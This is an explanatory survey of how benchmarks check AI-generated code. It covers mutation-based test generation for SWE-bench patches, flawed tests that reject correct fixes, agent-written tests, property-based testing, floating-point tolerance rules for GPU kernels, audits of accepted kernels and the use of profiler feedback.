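Li and colleagues' tool PROBE generates tests only where a mutant, an altered version of the developers' fix, has survived the existing tests. Each new test must pass on the developers' fix and fail on a surviving mutant. PROBE combines 32 standard mutation rules, such as swapping `>` and `>=`, with mutants written by GPT-5 mini. At least one mutant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks; mutants from GPT-5 mini survived in 380 and those from the standard rules in 50. When Li and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from ten leading agents, 329 of the 3,851 patches that had passed the existing tests failed. They inspected 66 of these and found one doubtful case.

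| Study | Passing patches | Method | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from 3 agents | All tests already in the repository | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Generated tests, then inspection of a sample | 11.0% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | Slicing and mutants | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 3,851, from 10 agents | Mutants | 8.5% |

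The last two figures are far apart even though the studies share some agents. One shared agent, ACoder, solved 76.4% of tasks according to the original tests, 69.0% according to Li and colleagues and 61.8% according to Yu and colleagues. Either PROBE misses many errors or SWE-ABS rejects some correct patches, and there is evidence for both. Li and colleagues also ran an older tool, UTBoost, on the same patches. It rejected 129 of them, but only 14 of those were among PROBE's 329, which suggests that any single tool misses many wrong patches.

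Some verdicts in SWE-ABS are debatable. In django-10973, the developers' fix changed how Django passes a database password to another program, converting the password to a string first. A new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches without the conversion fail it. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-string passwords. Whether those patches are wrong depends on how much a careful developer should have inferred from the issue.

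### Code that never runs and results that no test checks

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Coverage gaps are easy to find because a tool can record which lines ran. In django-11095, the developers added a method that website builders can override, and a default version for those who don't. Their test overrides the method, so the default never runs and the test would miss any mistake in it. Gaps like this are common. In the 211 tasks for which PROBE produced usable tests, the original tests ran on average only 40.8% of the lines in the code around the fix.

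A test can also run the right code but assert too little about the result. In django-9296, looping over a `Paginator`, which splits a long list into pages, should yield `Page` objects. The developers' test converts each item to a list and compares the contents. A patch that yields plain lists passes this test, but a website that reads a page's number will crash.

When tests miss an error, it is usually because they run the relevant code only on inputs for which a wrong version also gives the right answer, as with "NO" and "no". Li and colleagues found this in 43 of the 77 tasks with surviving mutants that they examined. In another 15 tasks, the tests skipped a path through the code, and in 13 the assertions were too weak. In the other 6, the error appeared only in certain environments, for example when the computer already had a database password set.

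In SWE-ABS, increasing coverage helped much less than adding tests aimed at mutants. The first tests that GPT-5 wrote exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and then adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251.

### Tests that reject correct patches

These studies examined only patches that had passed, so they could not find correct patches that the original tests rejected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description never mentioned.

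The task pylint-4551 is an example of the first fault. The issue is a request to add type information to a tool's diagrams of Python code. The developers put part of their solution in a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. A patch that draws correct diagrams but uses another name fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram. In sympy-18199, by contrast, the developers fixed three bugs at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

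A test that fails on the old code because of an import error and passes after the fix looks like a good fail-to-pass test. *SWE-Factory* (2025) introduces the term "error2pass" for tests that fail on the old code only because a function or dependency is missing, and recommends leaving tasks with such tests out of benchmarks. A checklist in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) flags a related fault, where a test compares the output with an exact name or message that appears only in the developers' fix.

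OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the 500. False rejects may not offset false accepts in the scores, because a model trained on the developers' fix can pass a test that other models have no fair chance of passing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the statement that Django had added it around version 4.1.

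OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers had judged 249 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a review by AI agents with a final human check had found 200 broken tasks. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient.

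Strengthening a test suite can add false rejects. In pytest-7205, the developers fixed a crash when displaying certain values and also cut the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue did not require this limit, but one of the tests generated for SWE-ABS did. Yu and colleagues found tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them by hand. PROBE filters them automatically. It rewrites the developers' fix without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, and drops any test that the rewritten fix fails. Renaming would not expose the 42-character test, so PROBE also uses a language model to judge whether each test checks behaviour or one particular implementation. The two filters removed 23% of the generated tests.

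### Tests that agents write themselves

Benchmarks can use the developers' tests because the developers have already fixed each issue. For a new issue there may be no such tests, so coding agents often write their own. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' patches meant to make software faster, found that only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. Of 30 merged patches that the researchers re-ran, nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

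Agents can easily write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code but checks the wrong thing. According to the instructions for a test-writing agent in *ExecCritic* (2026), a failure on the old code shows only that the code doesn't satisfy the assertion, not that the issue requires the asserted behavior. The agent should therefore require an exact value, message or order only if the issue, the documentation or an existing public test specifies it. Writing more tests doesn't solve this problem. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which grades agents' tests partly with mutants, better models wrote fewer and more precise tests.

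Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how well such tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. Their benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 candidate patches that coding agents had produced. On average, each task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. An agent writes a test suite for the issue, and the evaluator runs that suite on the old code, on the developers' fix and on every candidate. It then computes four rates:

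- *Reproduction* is the share of tasks for which the suite fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix.
- *Acceptance* is the share of correct patches that pass, averaged over tasks.
- *Rejection* is the share of wrong patches that fail, averaged over tasks.
- *Joint validation* is the share of tasks for which the suite reproduces the issue, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one.

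| Model that wrote the tests | Reproduction | Acceptance | Rejection | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 53.6% | 85.4% | 3.7% |

The gaps in joint validation between the first three models are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra generated some of the candidate patches, but Lu and colleagues did not evaluate how well it writes tests.

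Test suites written by models reject wrong patches more reliably than they accept correct ones. On the 110 tasks from one source, DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 96.8% of the wrong patches but accepted only 34.3% of the correct ones. As a rough guide, if half of an agent's patches are correct and its tests match GPT-5.6-sol's average rates, the tests would pass about 50% of the correct patches and at most 11% of the wrong ones. About four in five of the passing patches would then be correct, compared with one in two before testing, but about half of the correct patches would be rejected.

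The joint rate is a harsh measure because one wrong verdict among more than a hundred patches fails a task, and because Lu and colleagues had removed the tasks whose issues all their trial models could reproduce. "Correct" also means only that a patch passed the benchmark's official tests. The researchers tried to exclude tasks with faulty tests, but some doubtful labels remain. In one task, a setting of the web server Caddy should accept several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's suite didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled "wrong". It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled "correct". The issue specifies neither behaviour, so the official tests may be too strict about the order.

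Learning to write better tests also seems to make models better at repair. Lu and colleagues used these rates to select examples of test writing, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Its joint validation rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. Part of the gain may come from the additional training data rather than from how they selected it.

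### Stating a property instead of an exact answer

*Property-based testing* avoids some false rejects because the test does not prescribe an exact output. An engineer states a property that every correct version of the code must have, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that makes the code violate it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python.

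For the escaping functions in Django, one such property is that converting characters to codes and back should return the original text. Suppose the step in which `urlize()` converts codes back is a separate function called `unescape()`:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.text(alphabet="ab&<>\"'"))
def test_round_trip(text):
    assert unescape(escape(text)) == text
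```

By default, Hypothesis builds 100 strings from the seven characters listed and runs the test on each. Trae's patch fails on the first string that contains an apostrophe, because `escape()` turns the apostrophe into `&#x27;`, while `unescape()` still converts `&#39;` and leaves `&#x27;` unchanged. Hypothesis then simplifies the failing input as far as it can and reports a single apostrophe. A patch that used a different code for the apostrophe in both functions would pass.

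This freedom also lets wrong patches through. The old code passes the test without resolving the issue. Two functions that return every text unchanged would also pass, although a website that used them would let visitors insert their own HTML. The old code and these functions all fail the developers' test, which requires the exact new codes. The choice of inputs also matters. If the alphabet contained only letters, `escape()` would have nothing to convert, and Trae's patch would pass on every string.

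## Comparing numerical results with a reference implementation

A GPU kernel usually replaces code that already works. If a model writes a faster matrix multiplication, engineers can run it alongside the version in PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use to build models, and compare the results. This is differential testing, with the existing code as the reference implementation. The evaluator can test randomly generated inputs without anyone having to write down the right answers. But two correct kernels rarely return exactly the same numbers, so somebody has to decide how large a difference the evaluator should accept.

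### Why correct kernels disagree in their last digits

As with AlphaEvolve's tile sizes, the order in which a kernel adds numbers can change the result, because computers round after every addition. The change is not always confined to the last digits. In the standard 32-bit format, fp32, the numbers that a computer can store around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 can therefore be 0 or 1:

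```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. Faster kernels often split the sum differently from the kernels they replace, so a test that required identical results would reject many of the candidates engineers are looking for.

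How far two correct kernels can differ depends on the number format and on the length of the sum. Let *u* be the largest relative error from rounding once. It is about 0.00000006 in fp32, 0.0005 in fp16 and 0.004 in bf16. The last two are 16-bit formats that AI developers use to save memory and time. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives the standard bound for a sum of *n* products, which is the core of a matrix multiplication. The error is at most about

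*n* × *u* × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

If rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they partly cancel, and the total error in a sum of *n* products grows with √*n* instead of *n*. For 4,096 products in fp32, the worst-case error is about 0.024% of the sum of the products' absolute values, and the typical error is about 0.0004%.

Neither figure is a percentage of the result itself. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the rounding error can be as large as the result. In the example above, one of the two answers is wrong by 100%.

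### The tolerance rule

Most evaluators therefore accept an output *x* if it is close enough to the reference value *y*:

|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*y*|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative tolerance. The rule applies to every element of the output separately, and one element outside the limit fails the test. With both tolerances set to 0.01, it works out as follows:

| Reference value | Accepted outputs |
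|---|---|
| 1,000 | 989.99 to 1,010.01 |
| 1 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 0.0000025 | About −0.01 to 0.01 |

The relative part allows for rounding in large numbers. The absolute part handles results near zero, where cancellation can make the relative error very large. But it also leaves the test barely able to detect errors in outputs that are small throughout, as in the last row.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that relies on this rule, and many later projects have adopted its check. Each of its 250 tasks consists of a PyTorch program and a function that generates random inputs with fixed dimensions. The model writes a replacement for the program with its own kernels. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs and accepts the replacement if every output element is within tolerance each time. Both tolerances were originally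 0.01. The current code, which *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reproduces, uses 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for the 16-bit formats.

One task applies *softmax*, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The row has 393,216 elements, so the average share is about 0.0000025. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that a kernel returning only zeros passes this task. It would still pass with a tolerance of 0.0001, which is about 40 times the average share.

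### What five passes prove

Suppose a candidate fails on a fraction *e* of the inputs that the generator produces. It passes one random test with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent tests with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A kernel that fails on a fraction *e* of inputs passes five random tests with probability (1 − *e*)⁵, which is 59% when *e* is 10%. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives *e* ≈ 0.45, so five passes exclude only failure rates above about 45% at 95% confidence. A hundred passes exclude rates above 3%, and it takes about 300 to exclude rates above 1%.

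In practice, five tests catch far more than this suggests. Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 5 random inputs and then on 100, and each kernel either passed every test or failed every test. Fifty passed, 19 returned wrong values, and 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output with the wrong dimensions.

Each test compares a whole array, so it can detect a bug that affects very few elements. A 4,096 × 4,096 output has about 16.8 million elements. If a bug corrupts each element independently with a probability of one in a million, the chance that a test shows no error is about 1 in 20 million, so the failure rate *e* is almost 1. Most ordinary mistakes, such as reading from the wrong row, affect a much larger share of the output.

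A bug that five tests miss therefore probably causes failures on few or none of the generator's inputs, so more inputs from the same generator are unlikely to reveal it. In the version of KernelBench that Du and colleagues examined, the inputs lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a kernel that omits ReLU on these inputs still gives the right result every time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of relu(*x* − 2), which is zero for every *x* below 2. Its researchers sampled three generated kernels for each single-operation task, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests, and checked those tests by hand. They concluded that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

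### Which mistakes get through

Du and colleagues used mutation testing to measure how many faults KernelBench's check misses. They took correct kernels for 188 tasks and altered them using fixed rules, which produced 10,303 versions. For 7,384 of these, they found at least one input that exposed the fault and on which the original kernel still passed. KernelBench's check, which uses five random inputs and sets the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01, missed 16.9% of these faults.

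| Type of fault | Example | Faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus changed to minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Wrong choice between two equal maxima | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last part of an array skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Running total kept in 16 bits instead of 32 | 271 | 78.6% |

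The last figure reflects the specification as much as the check. Storing a total in 16 bits often changes the result by less than 1%, which a user who accepts a 1% tolerance may not consider a fault. The boundary faults are harder to excuse. The check misses them because the benchmark's arrays tend to divide evenly into blocks, so the code that handles leftover elements never runs.

Choosing better inputs helped more than adding more of them. With two inputs per task, one random and one chosen for that task, Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of the faults. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, they detected 94.8%.

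Whether a test exposes a boundary bug can depend on the array size. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted such a bug in a softmax kernel written in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. The kernel processes each row in a block whose length is a power of two, so a row of three elements leaves one place in a block of four unused. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each element and divides each result by their sum. The unused place should hold −∞, which adds nothing to the sum, but the faulty kernel puts 0 there, which adds 1. For a row of three zeros, it therefore returns 1/4 for each element instead of 1/3. A row of 256 elements fills its block exactly, so the kernel's output is correct.

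The buggy code failed 0 of 10 tests with regular sizes and 6 of 10 with boundary sizes. Tests with boundary sizes can still miss the bug because a row of one element needs no padding, and in a row that contains a large number, the extra 1 barely changes the sum.

This kernel was one of 24 in Sarkar's experiment, of which 15 were correct and 9 contained mistakes that language models are known to make. The new evaluator varied the dimensions, compared the results with a 64-bit calculation and used a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format. It rejected all 9 faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. Since Sarkar wrote the bugs, the result doesn't measure how often models make them.

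Sarkar also reports that a conventional test with one fixed size accepts all nine faulty kernels, which is doubtful for the cruder mistakes. One kernel, for example, omits a factor of 0.5, which doubles its output. In a follow-up, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) found that tests with only regular sizes caught this bug and four others every time. Across ten faulty kernels, tests with sizes of 1, 3 and 7 caught the bug in 78% of cases, and tests with sizes of 128, 256 and 512 in 64%. Neither set of sizes caused a correct kernel to fail.

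### A wrong formula that stays within tolerance

Some errors are too small to fail the test on any input. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) used a tool that compares kernels algebraically to find one in FlagGems, a library of kernels for language models. The error is in a kernel that performs *instance normalization*, which subtracts the mean from a group of values and divides by √(*v* + ε). *v* is the variance of the values, and ε is a tiny constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

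The kernel stores *r* = 1/√(*v* + ε). It later needs *v* again in order to update a running average of the variance. Since 1/*r*² equals *v* + ε, the kernel should subtract ε:

```
correct:   1/r² − ε = v
FlagGems:  1/r² + ε = v + 2ε
```

If the variance is 1, the kernel computes 1.00002. A test with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.0001 would accept anything up to 1.0002. The kernel's error is 0.00002 for every input, and the absolute tolerance alone allows five times that much, so, ordinary rounding aside, no input could make the kernel fail the test.

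The mistake matters when the variance is very small. If *v* is 0.000001, the kernel computes 0.000021, which is 21 times too large. A model that later normalizes with this value divides by about 0.0056 instead of 0.0033, so its outputs are 40% too small. Vu and Tan warn that the error could compound over millions of training steps and cause training to fail. However, the error in the running average cannot grow, because an average of values that are each too high by 2ε is also too high by 2ε. Serious harm would require data that hardly varies. A test with nearly constant inputs and no absolute tolerance could expose the bug.

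Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in published GPU libraries and sorted them by the main reason a test can overlook them:

| Reason | Example | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| The error is below the tolerance | The FlagGems variance | 6 |
| Random inputs rarely trigger it | A function that should return 0 for an input of exactly 0.5 returns 0.5 | 7 |
| It depends on leftover memory or on settings that the tests don't vary | A kernel adds its result to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero | 11 |
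| It affects memory that the test doesn't compare | A kernel writes 4,096 values into space reserved for 64 | 6 |
| Other | A kernel pairs the wrong elements, and no test covers that case | 52 |

They judged that differential testing could expose only 47 of the 82 bugs, even if it tried every possible input. This figure comes from assessing each bug, not from an experiment. Forty of those 47 bugs are in the "Other" row, where the method would work but the existing tests skip the relevant code, repeat the kernel's mistake or leave out a comparison.

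### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied stricter checks to a public collection of Triton kernels that language models had written. They kept 2,638 kernels that the collection's own evaluator had accepted, which in practice meant that it had recorded a speedup for them. They then tested these kernels with a set of twelve *gates*, each of which checks one requirement. The requirements come from *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposed language for specifying what a kernel must do. Two of the gates did not apply to this collection. The other ten gave the following results, with each rate calculated over the kernels to which the gate applied:

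| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinity appear in the same places as in the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Values are right on random and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Results are right for other array sizes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Totals stay in fp32 when the inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| Sums stay within a calculated rounding bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Results are right in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
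| Extremely small numbers get the same treatment as in the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
| Sums are right on inputs designed to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Five runs on the same input give identical results | 126 | 4.9% |
| The output is on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

Most of these gates use a tolerance that readers could dispute, so Shah and Shrestha also report a stricter count of failures that would occur at any tolerance. This count covers mishandled NaN or infinity, results that change between runs, outputs that share memory, GPU errors and failure to run at all. Shared memory is a clear bug because a second call to the kernel overwrites the result of the first. One matrix multiplication in the collection got its fourfold speedup by returning the same memory each time.

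| What counts as a failure | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any gate, or failure to run | 1,639 | 62.1% |
| The same, without the NaN and infinity gate | 1,132 | 42.9% |
| Only problems that no tolerance could excuse | 1,043 | 39.5% |
| The same, without the NaN and infinity gate | 229 | 8.7% |

Shah and Shrestha ran their own copy of KernelBench's original check on the same kernels. It accepted 2,472 of them, and 1,487 of those failed the new verifier. Only 14 kernels failed KernelBench's check and passed the verifier. They examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand, chosen to cover every type of failure. They judged 16 to be broken and 8 to depend on the tolerance, and they set aside the other 7 as outside the scope of the audit. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so it cannot give an overall rate, but it suggests that a rejected kernel is not always broken.

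### Is the NaN and infinity gate fair?

One gate places NaN and infinities at known positions in the input, then checks that the output has them in the same positions as the reference. NaN, short for "not a number", is what a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0, and most further calculations with NaN also give NaN. Without this gate, the share of kernels with inexcusable failures drops from 39.5% to 8.7%, so whether the higher figure is fair depends largely on whether the gate is a reasonable requirement.

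A GPU kernel that matches the reference on ordinary numbers can easily differ from it on NaN inputs. For example, PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN when its input is NaN, but a kernel that computes ReLU with the GPU's usual maximum instruction returns 0, because that instruction returns the numeric operand when the other is NaN.

Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so the module defines the correct behaviour. NaN can also reveal bugs. While developing their own kernels, they twice noticed bugs because NaN reached the output. A kernel that turned NaN into 0 would have let training continue with corrupted numbers.

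However, a KernelBench task requires only a faster version of some PyTorch code, and its input generator produces ordinary finite numbers. Functional equivalence concerns only *permitted* inputs, and a programmer could reasonably infer from the generator which inputs those are. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) restricted their own tests in *KernelMutate* to finite values. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have intended to support non-finite values.

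The gate compares the kernel with the reference. In Sarkar's comparison of test inputs, the evaluator treated any NaN in the output as an error, even when the reference returned the same NaN. On a mix of extreme inputs that included NaN and infinity, the evaluator caught 99% of the faulty cases but also rejected 94% of the correct ones.

The gate is therefore a sensible requirement for a kernel used in a training system where engineers rely on NaN to notice problems. Failing it is weaker evidence that the models failed at their task, since nobody had told them about the requirement. An engineer who needs this behaviour can state it in the specification and test for it.

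The 8.7% should also be interpreted with care. More than half of those 229 kernels are counted because their results changed between runs. This can happen when threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and some of PyTorch's own operations behave this way. But the 8.7% also excludes every comparison of ordinary values, including those that 608 kernels failed on random or extreme inputs. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, used a different method on another collection and found bugs in 600 of 6,988 kernels (8.6%) that had passed differential testing. The two percentages count different things, so their similarity is probably a coincidence.

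Whether a kernel is correct can also depend on which number formats it has to support. Li and colleagues tested 838 kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs. Of the 548 that passed five random tests, 136 failed a broader set of tests in fp32, the format in which the tasks run. Another 362 failed only with 16-bit inputs, mostly because they did not accept them, and their publishers had not clearly promised 16-bit support. Of the kernels that passed the five tests, 25% are faulty if the specification does not include 16-bit support, and 91% are faulty if it does.

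### What tighter tolerances cost

Lowering the tolerance can expose errors that a looser test misses. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepts a kernel only if its output is within 0.0001 of PyTorch's. *The FM Agent* (2025) uses the same figure and justifies it as matching the precision of fp16. But fp16 is less precise than that, since the smallest fp16 number above 1 is about 1.00098. With absolute and relative tolerances both set to 0.0001, an fp16 test would reject a result that differed from a reference value of 1 by a single rounding step. The figure is reasonable for fp32, where the steps are about 8,000 times smaller.

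Lower tolerances catch more errors. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) set the absolute tolerance for each operation from the errors of a correct kernel. Sarkar recorded the largest error in each test case, took the value that 95% of these errors stayed below, and multiplied it by 1.5. For one attention kernel in fp16, this made the tolerance 2,184 times smaller. Across seven faulty kernels, the share of test cases that failed rose from 73.2% to 82.4%. False rejects rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 tests of correct kernels.

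A false-reject rate of 1.1% may not hold for other inputs. Shi applied the same method to kernels from three widely used libraries, with PyTorch as the reference. The resulting tolerances rejected between 31% and 41% of later runs of correct kernels. A tolerance based on one set of inputs can be too small for another because rounding errors grow with the length of a sum and with cancellation. For one normalization kernel, Shi found that correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows with almost no variation.

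Sometimes the reference is less accurate than the program being tested. In one of Shi's examples, the correct value was 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch, working in bf16, returned 0.0018158, 24% too high. The test rejected the kernel because of PyTorch's error. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks in which the official fp32 reference differed from a 64-bit version of itself by more than the benchmark's tolerance, so a verdict of correct or incorrect on those tasks means very little.

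More extreme inputs can also cause false rejects. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published testing method that draws inputs from a very wide range of magnitudes, and the reconstruction rejected correct kernels 107 times. Multiplying all inputs by a large factor also multiplies the rounding errors. Where positive and negative terms cancel, the result can stay near zero, so the relative tolerance allows almost no error, and the absolute tolerance doesn't grow with the inputs.

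Shi tested 400 tolerance settings on kernels from the Liger library and 53 deliberately faulty versions to measure the trade-off between catching faults and rejecting correct runs. Among settings that rejected no more than 1% of correct runs in any group of inputs, the best caught 31 of the 53 faulty versions. Settings that caught 50 rejected at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs and at least 35% on rows with almost no variation.

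Developers seem to respond to false rejects by loosening their tests. From the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, had both tolerances at 0.5 for most of its settings, and a kernel that used a wrong memory address passed it. The developers later fixed the bug and lowered the tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01.

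Shi's alternative, numoracle, calculates a separate limit for each output element from the actual inputs. An engineer writes down the intended calculation and states where the kernel rounds and in which format. The tool runs this description in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks how large the error could become at each step. Elements that result from heavy cancellation get wider limits than other elements. On the Liger kernels, numoracle caught 50 of the 53 faults and rejected none of the 1,680 correct runs.

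Checking the outputs took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel, but still only 5 to 14 milliseconds per call on a recent GPU. The description is a bigger problem than the running time, because a mistake in it can cause false rejects or let errors through. The guarantee against false rejects also depends on assumptions about how the chip rounds. The choice of inputs still matters, since numoracle missed three faults in which the tiny constant ε was in the wrong place, until Shi tested them on rows with almost no variation.

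## Feedback from running on the target hardware

A kernel that returns the right numbers is useless if it is slower than the one it replaces, and the reliable way to check its speed is to run it on the target chip. Running it there also exposes failures that a reader of the code can miss. The chip's compiler may reject the code, or the kernel may request more memory than the chip has, or read outside its arrays and crash.

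The evaluator uses these results to reject candidates and to give the model feedback in the form of an error message, a running time, or a record of which part of the kernel took longest.

### Rejecting broken candidates

*EvoEngineer* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to optimise 91 CUDA kernels. The evaluator compiled each candidate, then compared its output with the reference implementation's. In the most reliable configuration, 69.8% of the code passed both steps. The models date from 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

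A run without a crash is weak evidence that a kernel uses memory correctly. If a kernel writes past the end of its array, the next address often belongs to another array in the same program, so the GPU carries out the write and corrupts that array without reporting an error.

Tools that look for such errors while a kernel runs miss many of them. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate memory error. The main memory checker in Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer caught 18 of the 144 errors it applied to. In 134 of the programs, the error had an observable effect when no tool was running, such as a changed value, so a test that examined the affected memory could have caught it. Singh and colleagues chose the programs to cover many kinds of error, not to match how often each occurs,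 so the checker may do better on everyday bugs.

Some invalid memory accesses have no effect on current chips. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, a 2025 paper, examines a convolution kernel that a language model wrote for Stanford researchers and that ran at 180% of PyTorch's speed. The kernel reads outside its region of shared memory, the fast memory that a group of threads shares. Current GPUs return zeros for these reads, so the kernel passes its tests, but they may cause errors on future GPUs.

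### Telling the model what to change

Zhang and colleagues measured the two uses of feedback separately in CudaForge, where one model writes kernels and a second, the Judge, comments on them. Each task allowed up to ten rounds. On the 250 KernelBench tasks, with OpenAI's o3 in both roles, Zhang and colleagues got these results:

| Feedback from the Judge | Correct kernels | Average speed relative to PyTorch |
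|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 97.6% | 1.22× |
| Performance only | 88.4% | 1.51× |
| Both | 97.6% | 1.68× |

Comments on errors made the kernels more reliable, and comments on performance made them faster. For performance comments, the Judge used a *profiler*, a tool that records what happens inside the chip while a program runs. One task was to compute cross-entropy, a common measure of a model's error. The profiler showed that 23.7% of the active *warps* were waiting at barriers, points in the code where threads stop until the others arrive. A warp is a group of usually 32 threads that the GPU schedules together. The Judge suggested that threads in the same warp exchange values directly, which cut the number of barriers from 16 to 2. The kernel's speed rose from 1.66 to 2.42 times PyTorch's. Two rounds later, a new version returned wrong numbers because one thread used a variable that had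 not been set, and the Judge switched to explaining how to fix the error.

On a sample of 25 tasks, CudaForge reached an average of 1.77 times PyTorch's speed when the Judge received 24 selected profiler measurements, but only 1.41 times when it received all of them. Using the full set also raised the cost per kernel from about $0.30 to $1.

A profile describes only the current program. It can show that a kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory, but not whether a different algorithm would need less memory traffic. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) also calculates the shortest time the hardware would allow. If a task must move 2 GB of data and the chip's memory can transfer 2 TB per second, no kernel can finish in less than 1 ms. A kernel that takes 1.1 ms is hardly worth further work, but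 one that takes 5 ms may be. On 59 KernelBench tasks, guidance based on this limit raised the average speedup of a GPT-5 mini agent from 1.27x to 1.56x. A measured time below the limit suggests that the kernel skipped some of the work or that the timer was wrong.

### How to time a kernel

A CPU normally launches a GPU kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer that stops when the launch command returns measures little more than the launch. To time the kernel's execution, the evaluator can wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer, or have the GPU record timestamps before and after the kernel. The first method includes launch time and the second mostly excludes it, so the evaluator must use the same method for every candidate.

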